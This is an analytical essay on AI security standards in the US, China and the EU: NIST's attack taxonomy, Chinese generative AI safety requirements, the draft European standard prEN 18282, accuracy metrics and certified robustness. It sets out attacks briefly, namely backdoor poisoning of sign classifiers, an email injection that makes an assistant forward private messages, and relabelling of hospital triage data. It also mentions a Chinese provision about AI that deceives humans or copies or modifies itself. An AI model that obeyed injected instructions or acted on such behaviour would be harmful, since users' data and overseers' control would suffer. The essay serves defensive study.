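The yellow-square attack on stop signs is an example of what NIST calls backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). It targets the integrity of a predictive system, and the attacker must control both the training data and later inputs. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both. A defender can therefore stop the attack by blocking either kind of access. A carmaker cannot prevent people from putting squares on road signs, so it should concentrate on the training data.

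An email with a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant forward private messages is an example of indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). In this case, it is a privacy attack on a generative system already in use. With numbered attacks, people in different organisations can be sure they mean the same one, even when machine learning researchers and security engineers use different words for it.

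### What NIST says about defences

NIST acknowledges that little protection is available. Modern cryptography often rests on mathematical proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

Some of the obstacles are theoretical. Researchers have shown that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a robust classifier, so a developer who adds a filter to catch altered images before they reach the classifier still faces the original problem. For language models, NIST cites a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

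Defences can also reduce performance. Suppose one road-sign classifier labels 97% of ordinary signs and 40% of attacked ones correctly, while another manages 93% and 60%. The right choice depends on how likely an attack is. A third classifier that scored 93% and 40% would be a poor choice, because each of the others matches it on one measure and beats it on the other. NIST recommends considering such measures together when comparing defences. It also notes that published results often cannot be compared because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and that many defences appear powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack.

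Since no current defence fully prevents indirect prompt injection, NIST suggests that designers assume it can happen whenever a model reads untrusted material. They might, for example, let one model read incoming email and give another, which never sees the raw messages, permission to send replies. A successful injection would then do less damage. NIST still considers testing worthwhile, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out.

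NIST's taxonomy sets no requirements, so a company can use it to decide what to test but cannot pass or fail it. NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept, because it says this depends too much on the application. It also states that following the taxonomy provides no legal defence.

ETSI has used the taxonomy this way in its European standard, TS 104 223, which lists it as further reading for the principle on evaluating threats. The standard cites the 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition, which has more on generative AI, came out three weeks before ETSI finished the standard.

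### Changes of administration

NIST's work on attacks has continued under three administrations while presidential orders on AI have changed. In February 2019, during his first term, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing NIST to plan the government's involvement in AI standards. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed a much broader order. It directed NIST to write guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government.

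Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending its reporting duty. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In March NIST nevertheless published the new edition of the taxonomy, which still listed the US AI Safety Institute among its authors' employers. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, all more politically divisive subjects than attacks on AI systems.

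As this history shows, a president can quickly impose AI security duties by executive order, but the next president can cancel them in a day. NIST's voluntary text lasted longer, partly because it required nothing of companies.

NIST has since shifted its attention towards AI agents. The 2025 taxonomy covered them in half a page and described research on their security as being at an early stage. In January 2026 the renamed center asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative on standards for them. NIST had also released a preliminary draft in December 2025 that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The request for information and the draft are both early steps, and neither gives developers a test to pass.

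### China: a standard written to support regulation

In China, regulation came first and the technical text followed within months. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains that seven authorities issued the binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

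TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, then specified what the providers' assessment should contain. It published a draft in October 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 29 February 2024. The final version's introductory provisions state that the document supports the Interim Measures and that providers should submit an assessment based on it when they file.

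TC260 issued this text as a technical document rather than a national standard because companies needed it urgently, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. This let the committee skip the open call for drafting organisations that a standard requires. Chinese and foreign companies could ask questions at closed briefings and send comments by email. No European company was among the main drafters. The committee invited drafters for the full standard only when it released the finished technical document.

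The committee published a draft of that standard in May 2024, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. The final version, GB/T 45654, appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November. About 40 organisations drafted it, including Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### What the Chinese standard measures

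The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is far more specific than the British code. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a random sample and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The suggested test bank has at least 2,000 questions, and the provider updates it monthly. There are also at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

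Most of these numbers concern content. The 31 risks include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate medical information. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean "safety" or "security", and the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, treats the thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. That seems too generous, since the 90% rule measures the content of a model's test answers rather than its capabilities.

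The standard requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks and to regularly inspect models for backdoors, but these requirements have no equivalent of the 90% threshold. Meeting that threshold is also only weak evidence of security, because an attacker can look for one question that works and keep using it, as with altered road signs.

TC260 also left two provisions of the 2024 document out of the main text of the 2025 standard. In one, TC260 told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware and biological or chemical weapons. In the other, it required services built on another company's foundation model to use one that the authorities had on file.

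### How closely drafting and regulation are joined

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but a provider that needs to file has a strong reason to follow it because it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes the Chinese government as licensing generative AI services, and contrasts this with America's voluntary approach to red-teaming. It is less certain how strictly officials apply the standard. In a note on the translation, CSET questions whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

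TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). In 2026 the regulator proposed a *mandatory* national standard on the security of AI agents, with the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile leading the drafting. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could hinder innovation.

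By the end of July the authorities had approved that project, and TC260 had published a separate draft guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). The consultation on the guide closed on 12 August, two weeks after it opened.

Close ties still do not eliminate delay. The regulator issued draft rules on humanlike AI companions in December 2025, and TC260 planned a mandatory standard in parallel. After the final rules came out in April 2026, the committee had to revise its draft heavily to match them. SESEC reported that the committee expected approval for publication in April 2027, a year after the rules. European drafters had a similar problem when they began work on standards for an AI Act that was still changing.

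### Comparing the three

| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 2 years from guidelines to European standard | Over 4 years from first draft to first final taxonomy | 6 months from binding rules to technical document, 20 months to national standard |
| Authority | Voluntary | Voluntary | Formally voluntary, but supports compulsory assessments |
| Openness | Public consultation, then approval by national standards bodies | Public drafts | Public draft, but closed briefings and no open call for drafters at first |
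| Testability | Requirements, mostly without measurable levels | No requirements | Sample sizes and pass rates, mainly for content |

China was quickest, and its committee had the clearest reason to hurry because the rules already applied. Britain consulted widely before it went to ETSI, so ETSI's committee could move fast and outsiders still had a say earlier in the process. NIST had no such deadline, and a taxonomy of current attacks benefits from waiting for research. The starting points also differ, and the British route to a European standard took only ten months if counted from the code instead of the guidelines.

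A binding text is not necessarily easier to test against than a voluntary one. China's standard is formally voluntary but sets numerical levels, which the EU's binding Article 15 does not. This is probably due more to the standard's subject than to its legal status, because a reviewer can compare an answer with a list of forbidden content and count the failures. Resistance to attack depends on the threat model, and none of the three countries' texts sets a pass mark for it.

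The comparison cannot show that working without a broad law is faster or better. In all three cases, an official text became a standard or a common reference, so the comparison leaves out guidance that nobody took up. The countries also differ in their political systems, their courts and the size of their AI industries, any of which could explain the differences in the table. Publication dates also do not measure whether companies' systems became harder to attack.

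The cases are also not fully independent. ETSI cites NIST, and a researcher from a British government institute helped write NIST's 2025 taxonomy. The speakers on international standards at TC260's March 2026 meeting included Li Tieyan, Huawei's chief AI security expert and a vice chair of the ETSI committee that had adopted the British code.

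## What the texts require when read closely

If a text is clear, two competent assessors applying it to the same system should reach the same verdict. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this for the AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, for uses such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each extract concerned one of five articles of the Act. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, then independently rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

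The raters' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. One consistently harsh rater and one consistently lenient rater lowered the agreement, which would have been 0.786 without them. The raters disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s for its risk management.

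Real assessors might agree more often than the raters did. The raters were lawyers, law graduates and students who read short extracts, could not test anything, and had no harmonised standards or court rulings to guide them. A language model could apply one reading to every file, and the best of the ten that Marino and colleagues tried came within a point of the median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. But some of the other models were clearly more lenient than the experts, so the result would depend on which model was used, much as it now depends on the assessor.

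### The draft cybersecurity standard

prEN 18282, the May 2026 draft for Article 15's cybersecurity duty, could reduce this disagreement. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The free preview contains the contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions, and DIN sells the full text from €149.80.

The provider works through seven steps, each with its own clause. It determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities, identifies threats, determines which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests the system and documents the work. Circumstances are the particular, short-term conditions that create or shape a risk. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a part on linking vulnerabilities and threats to one another and to measures.

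The draft has five kinds of measure for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack, and controlling means limiting or containing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The draft covers threats specific to generative models in one clause of about a page, with no subdivisions.

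The draft's introduction sets out four principles for reading the rest. The draft applies to high-risk systems, though others can use it. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary protection of servers and passwords to other standards. A provider can justify alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable". The fourth principle is that no set of measures can eliminate every risk.

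### A hospital triage classifier

The AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a classifier that uses each arriving patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and complaint to classify the case as "immediate", "urgent" or "can wait". Every month the supplier retrains it on the hospitals' records, treating the nurse's final choice of category as correct. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the draft.

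The relevant circumstances include the monthly retraining and the flow of records from many hospitals. The supplier also lists what needs protection, such as the records, the labels and the trained model. One vulnerability is that the supplier accepts the hospitals' labels without checking them. The matching threat is an extortionist who uses a stolen hospital login to relabel patients with chest pain as "can wait". Few people have both the access and the motive, but a patient with a heart attack could wait for hours, so the supplier decides that it needs measures against this risk.

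| Kind of measure | What the supplier might do about data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Require a second person to approve any change to a label |
| Detect | Have senior nurses relabel a random sample of records and compare the results |
| Respond | Stop retraining and return to last month's model |
| Resolve | Remove the altered records, close the stolen login and retrain |
| Control | Send every patient with chest pain to a nurse, whatever the classifier answers |

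For the test, the supplier alters 100 of the 50,000 records in a copy of the training data. Its checks find 70 of them, and it retrains the classifier with the other 30 still in place. The classifier now wrongly classifies 12 of 500 test patients with serious chest pain as able to wait, up from 5 before the attack. Nurses make the same mistake with 15 in 500.

One assessor might pass the system because it still makes fewer dangerous errors than the nurses, while another might fail it because a small attack more than doubled those errors and a real attacker could alter more than 100 records. The draft's promise of objective criteria depends heavily on its clause on acceptance criteria. If the clause fixes a level and a basis for comparison, both assessors should reach the same verdict. If it lets the supplier choose the level, they can agree only on whether the supplier met the level it chose.

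The final step is to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and write instructions for the hospital. Because the documents follow the same chain, an assessor can quickly spot a threat with no measure against it. An omission near the start is harder to notice. If the supplier never considers the unchecked labels, nothing later in its file will look incomplete. A compulsory annex of AI-specific assets gives all assessors the same starting list, but the annex with examples of threats and measures is only informative.

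### Where assessors could read the draft differently

The draft has two definitions of risk. The general one comes from the AI Act and combines the probability and severity of harm. The other defines cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident, and a note links it to harm to an organisation. An assessor who relied on that note might think first of a hospital having to close its triage desk, whereas one who used the AI Act's definition would more readily think of harm to the patient. The introduction mentions harm to health, which favours the broader reading.

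Some attacks also fit two definitions. In prEN 18282, data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, as well as with training data, so it overlaps with indirect prompt injection. If somebody hides an instruction in a medical guideline that a triage chatbot looks up, one assessor could expect the measures against poisoning and another the measures for generative models. The definition of an adversarial example refers to a "small" change that causes "significantly different" behaviour, but does not quantify either term or mention intent.

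The principle on alternatives leaves even more to judgement. There are sound reasons for this. Some techniques suit only certain types of model and many defences are immature, so a rigid list could make providers install a useless measure or prevent them from using a better one. But suppose the triage supplier replaces the nurses' relabelling with an automatic check because hospitals are short of staff. It is unclear whether the shortage means relabelling is not reasonably attainable or merely expensive.

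Providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own conformity, so a provider would often be the first to judge its own justification for skipping a requirement. It must put that justification in the technical documentation, where an authority can later challenge it. The principle's use of "can" is also a problem, because standards normally use "can" for possibility and "may" for permission. The drafters replaced "may" with "can" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system for this reason. Read strictly, the principle means only that alternatives are possible, not that a provider has permission to skip a requirement. The drafters probably meant permission, and they could make that clear by changing "can" to "may".

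### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) that robustness is underspecified because it is not a fixed property of a system. Most definitions share the idea that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, but somebody still has to decide what counts as small and which outputs matter. The definition in TR 24029-1, which covers "any circumstances", does not help with either question.

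The texts divide the question of robustness in two. "Robustness of what" concerns the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones, while a shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alarms. "Robustness to what" concerns the disturbances the system must withstand, which depend on its use, its data and the type of model. Blur and bad weather matter for photographs, and typing errors and changed words matter for text.

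Their main example compares two studies of medical image classifiers, both convolutional neural networks. One network was built to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other was built to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the disturbance, but a good result on one test would be little evidence of a good result on the other.

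Tamponi and colleagues attribute the different tests to the different settings. This explanation is only partly convincing. The kidney researchers also trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from Aachen, and an attacker could alter an X-ray. The researchers' interests may explain the choice of tests equally well. If so, the case for a more specific text is stronger, because two providers of the same system could also choose different tests.

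The paper proposes standards in layers. General standards would contain shared terms and principles, and standards for fields such as healthcare would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also keep a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and supervised test environments, and providers could propose additions between official updates. Tamponi and colleagues believe this would better satisfy the criterion in the checklist for harmonised standards that the mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices.

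For the triage classifier, a healthcare standard could require tests with missing readings, with patients from a new hospital and during a flu epidemic. Two assessors would then at least look at the same results. But the proposal would require many more standards from a committee already short of experienced drafters. New methods in the repository would only be informative until the standards organisations adopted them. Someone would also still have to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

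### The choices inside an accuracy score

Checking accuracy requires judgement, though it seems easier because a classifier's answers are right or wrong. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Each involves deciding which errors matter. Their example is a detector for melanoma, but the same choices arise in triage.

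Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients need immediate treatment, and a hospital is comparing two classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients found | 190 | 160 |
| Critical patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 285 | 40 |
| Recall (*R*) | 95% | 80% |
| Precision (*P*) | 40% | 80% |
| All answers that are right | 97.1% | 99.2% |

B gives more right answers but misses four times as many critical patients. Developers often combine precision and recall in an F-score,

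F = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, A scores 0.56 and B 0.80. With β = 2, A scores 0.75 and B still leads. Only with β = 3 does A overtake B, by 0.84 to 0.80. A report that gave only the final score would hide this choice, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately.

The developer could instead decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient. If that number is U, A's errors are as bad as 10U + 285 false alarms and B's are as bad as 40U + 40, so A is better when U is more than about 8. This makes the judgement explicit but does not settle it. Some ethicists deny that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service at all.

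Assessors can also disagree about how to interpret a measurement. A's recall of 95% was measured on only 200 critical patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. If the threshold is 93%, one assessor could pass A on the measured value and another could fail it because the interval extends below the threshold. A test sample with the right proportions of women and of black patients may also contain very few black women, so poor results for them could go unnoticed.

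The threshold also depends on the classifier's role. A system that replaces a nurse probably needs to perform at least as well as one, but it is debatable whether that means an average nurse or the best. A system that only gives a second opinion may not need to perform as well. The AI Act requires providers to list their metrics and justify them, but it does not prescribe a metric or the form of the justification.

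Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the many uses the Act covers, and they expect the harmonised standard to deal mostly with procedure. Their argument is strong against a single threshold for every system, but weaker against a threshold for one well-defined use, such as triage of adults in emergency departments. They doubt that standards for particular tasks would set such thresholds, because standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. These are practical obstacles that a medical regulator, for example, might be able to overcome.

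### An audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the security gaps in guidance of this kind. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ALTAI (the final version of the EU expert group's checklist), and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. They found 136 provisions that could weaken security if an organisation implemented them as written. They agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on the same kind of scale as in *AIReg-Bench*, though they were judging the texts rather than a system's compliance with them.

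The causes they assigned are the most useful result. They attributed 60 concerns to processes without enough instructions, 33 to ambiguous wording, 31 to weak data protection and 12 to unenforceable controls. Missing or vague instructions accounted for about two-thirds of the concerns. For example, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

The audit's scores for the three frameworks are much less reliable, as a recalculation from its own counts shows.

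| | NIST | ALTAI | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Rated high or extremely high risk | 49 | 17 | 19 |
| Share rated high or extremely high | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Published "compliance-security gap" | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| Published "attack vector potential" | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Share of concerns with the most common cause | 41% | 68% | 37% |

The audit defines the "compliance-security gap" as the share of the researchers' concerns that they rated high or extremely high, but presents it as the share of risks that a framework leaves unaddressed. The figure excludes risks that the framework handles well, so it cannot show what proportion is unaddressed. The printed counts also give almost the same result for all three documents, not the reported range of 69% to 80%. Elsewhere the paper gives NIST's gap as 56%, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

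Another score measures each cause's share of the total risk. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI's average of 0.33 is higher than the others' 0.25 only because its concerns had three causes instead of four.

The "attack vector potential" has a similar problem. It combines each cause's share of the concerns with its share of the total risk. If the two shares are about equal, the score should be the sum of the squared shares of concerns, and this sum does reproduce all three published values. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause. The score therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are among causes rather than how easily someone could attack a system.

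Four outside experts checked only a subset of the findings, and the researchers did not estimate how many problems they had missed. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also acknowledges that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were not designed as security standards. Some of its real-world examples, such as a biased recruitment tool and an unfair exam-grading algorithm, have little to do with attackers. The audit is reasonable evidence that careful readers find these texts vague, but not that one framework is safer than another.

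### General wording or thresholds

Vague requirements have advantages. If legislators had written a test against the adversarial examples of 2019 into law, systems that fail against newer attacks could still pass it, and the law would not cover prompt injection. A general duty to resist attacks covers newer attacks and prompt injection without amendment. It also applies to both a credit-scoring model and a lift, and lets people who know how a system is used decide which errors are worst.

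Critics can reply that a durable duty is of little use if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, under the EU's own approach to product law, legislators should word the essential requirements precisely enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without standards. The disagreement among the raters in *AIReg-Bench* suggests that Article 15 is not yet that precise. The Act leaves open which numerical threshold corresponds to an "appropriate" level of robustness, a question that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes in a compliance checklist for providers.

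Courts have defined phrases such as "reasonable care" case by case, which defenders of general wording can cite in its favor. Courts could do the same with "appropriate", but it would take years of disputes, and the uncertainty would harm the first companies and patients affected.

Numeric thresholds can make it immediately clear whether a system complies. If a standard allowed a triage classifier to miss at most 2% of critical patients and specified the test data, two assessors would almost always reach the same verdict. Hospitals could compare products, and a small supplier would not need lawyers to interpret a word like "appropriate".

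The main objection to a numerical threshold is that it can be precise but wrong. Developers may tune a system only to pass the test, and passing against one attack may be little evidence of robustness to the next. Whether current tests measure robustness reliably is a question for laboratory evidence. The number also depends on choices about metrics, test data and acceptable harm, though it looks purely technical. Supporters of thresholds can answer that providers make the same choices anyway, usually in private files, whereas a committee would make them once for everyone, in a draft open to comment.

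A compromise is to check what the provider has done. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into checks of whether someone has tested the system under extreme loads and on unusual cases, whether the provider monitors changes in the data, and whether engineers have deliberately introduced faults to see how the system responds. Assessors should agree on these fairly easily. But the triage supplier could do all three and still sell a classifier that wrongly assigns people with heart attacks to the waiting room.

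*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends standards that are measurable and keep up with changing threats. The usual revision procedure makes that difficult. It would be easier if the law kept the general duty, a standard for each use specified the metrics, test data and type of attacker, and a shorter document that is quicker to revise contained the thresholds. Assessors could then agree on the measurements even while the acceptable level was disputed. Engineers can estimate how many critical patients a triage system will miss, but health authorities or legislators should decide what number is acceptable, because they answer to the public for it.

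## Laboratory evidence on whether robustness can be measured

A pass mark for robustness is useful only if laboratories can measure robustness reliably. They can estimate how often a classifier fails on inputs like those in a test, and they can measure how it performs against particular attacks. In some cases they can prove that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the classifier's answer. A standards writer has to know which of these a score measures, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

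### Local robustness

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier *f* robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε,

where *d* is a measure of distance between inputs and ε is the largest distance allowed. This is local robustness. It has the same form as the rotation requirement that ISO/IEC 24029-2 would allow, with a distance in place of a set of rotations.

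There are several ways to measure the distance between two images. One is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a limit of 4/255 lets an attacker move every value in the image by up to four steps, which people can hardly see. Another measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The draft European definition of an adversarial example refers to a "small" change, which can be tested only once somebody chooses a measure and a value for the limit, ε.

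Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within an allowed distance. Researchers cannot check every possible change, so they find an upper bound on this share by attacking the classifier and a lower bound by proving that no allowed change alters its label for particular inputs.

### Tested and proved robustness

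An attack program searches for an alteration to an image that changes the classifier's label. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust at that image. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak. A proof can establish that no such alteration exists, but a failed attempt at a proof does not show that there is one.

Suppose a road-sign classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Attacks change 300 of those labels, and a program proves that 350 others cannot change. The robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, so a developer who advertises 60% is quoting the highest figure the evidence allows.

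A stronger attack lowers the upper estimate of a classifier's robustness. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give scores for four robust classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. One classifier labelled 46.5% correctly under a 100-step version of Projected Gradient Descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. If the pass mark were 45%, this classifier would pass when tested with Projected Gradient Descent but fail with AutoAttack.

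The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data. This makes a classifier harder to fool but gives no proof of how robust it is. Conversely, a very simple classifier can be easy to analyse and still be fragile, in which case the analysis can prove that a tiny change is enough to alter its answer.

Exact proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reported that leading methods for analysing a finished network could need five minutes per image, and still left at least a fifth of the images undecided, even on a small network. It is quicker to design the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate *L* as the input changes. For Euclidean distance, the label is then safe within

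(top score − second score) / (*L*√2).

If "stop" scores 3, "speed limit 80" scores 1, and *L* is 1, the safe distance is about 1.41. The calculation takes no longer than classifying the image, but the design restricts what the network can learn.

### A certificate by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, however large. The developer makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most frequent label becomes the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much an attacker can alter the photograph without changing that answer.

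Suppose the photograph shows a stop sign and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The developer classifies 100,000 noisy copies and calculates from the results, with 99.9% confidence, that the probability *p* of the label "stop" on a noisy copy is at least 0.9. The certified radius is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

Here Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

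An attacker who alters the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between "stop" and the other labels is a flat surface perpendicular to the shift, 0.64 from the original photograph. A shift of 0.32 would still leave at least 74% of the copies on the "stop" side. A shift of 0.64 could reduce this to 50%, and "stop" may then lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary is worse, so the certificate covers every alteration within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented.

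A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker could change a single colour value by 163 steps, 1,000 values by about five steps each, or all of the roughly 150,000 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by only 0.4 of a step each. Tests with a limit of 4/255 allow four steps for every value, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 6 for the same photograph. Certified and tested scores therefore often refer to very different amounts of change, and a buyer should not compare them directly.

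### What the certificate does not cover

Like other local proofs, the certificate covers only one photograph, and the developer needs a new certificate after retraining the classifier. Fog, a sticker or a rotation of a few degrees can change a photograph's colour values by far more than 0.64 in total, even though a person would still see a stop sign.

A certified answer can also be wrong. If the classifier already reads the stop sign as a speed limit, the certificate shows only that small changes will not correct the mistake. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The same can happen when poisoned training data has taught the classifier to mislabel signs with a yellow square, because the wrong label may be very stable. A certificate for the plain sign does not cover this case, because adding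 the square moves the image well outside the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade users to neglect other protections, which they call security theatre. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted people, since an attacker can use them to avoid searching where no harmful alteration exists. Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that a system could refuse to answer, or call a person, whenever it cannot certify an input. If the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius, the model must give the original image the same label as the altered one, so the attack has not changed its answer. This argument is correct, but it needs a separate reason to believe that attackers will make only small changes, and an attacker who uses stickers has no reason to keep the changes small.

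### What 3,000 tests can establish

Random testing is often enough to measure the rate of ordinary failures. Suppose a carmaker picks 3,000 photographs at random from those its cars have taken, and the classifier reads every sign correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The carmaker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

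In general, *n* tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests. At the 0.1% limit, a car that passes 50 signs a day could still misread one every 20 days.

The result holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, tests on photographs taken in Spain in June are poor evidence of how a system will perform in Norway in January. A developer could also keep drawing new samples until one produced no failures. A standard can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every attempt.

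Attackers choose their inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, harmful alterations take little computation to produce but rarely occur by chance, so even three million random photographs might not include one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that attackers can often reduce classifiers with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but the developer generates the noise and so knows its exact distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of future road conditions, let alone of future attackers.

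### Current results and their cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each of three collections of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
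|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to each colour value | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Most robust model: accuracy without attack | 93.6% | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model: accuracy under attack | 75.3% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| Best ordinary model: accuracy without attack | 99.5% | 96.1% | 91.0% |
| Average loss of ordinary accuracy across robust models of all designs | 7.6 points | 17.5 points | 8.5 points |

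The last row is the best estimate of how much worse robustness makes a model, because it compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The best ordinary models often have other advantages, such as a better design. Bunzel found exact matches for all the ImageNet models but had to use similar designs for many of the others.

Robust models now sacrifice less ordinary accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now. Mangal and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inevitable. If images that deserve different labels are always far enough apart, a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust must exist in theory, though current training methods may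 not be able to find it.
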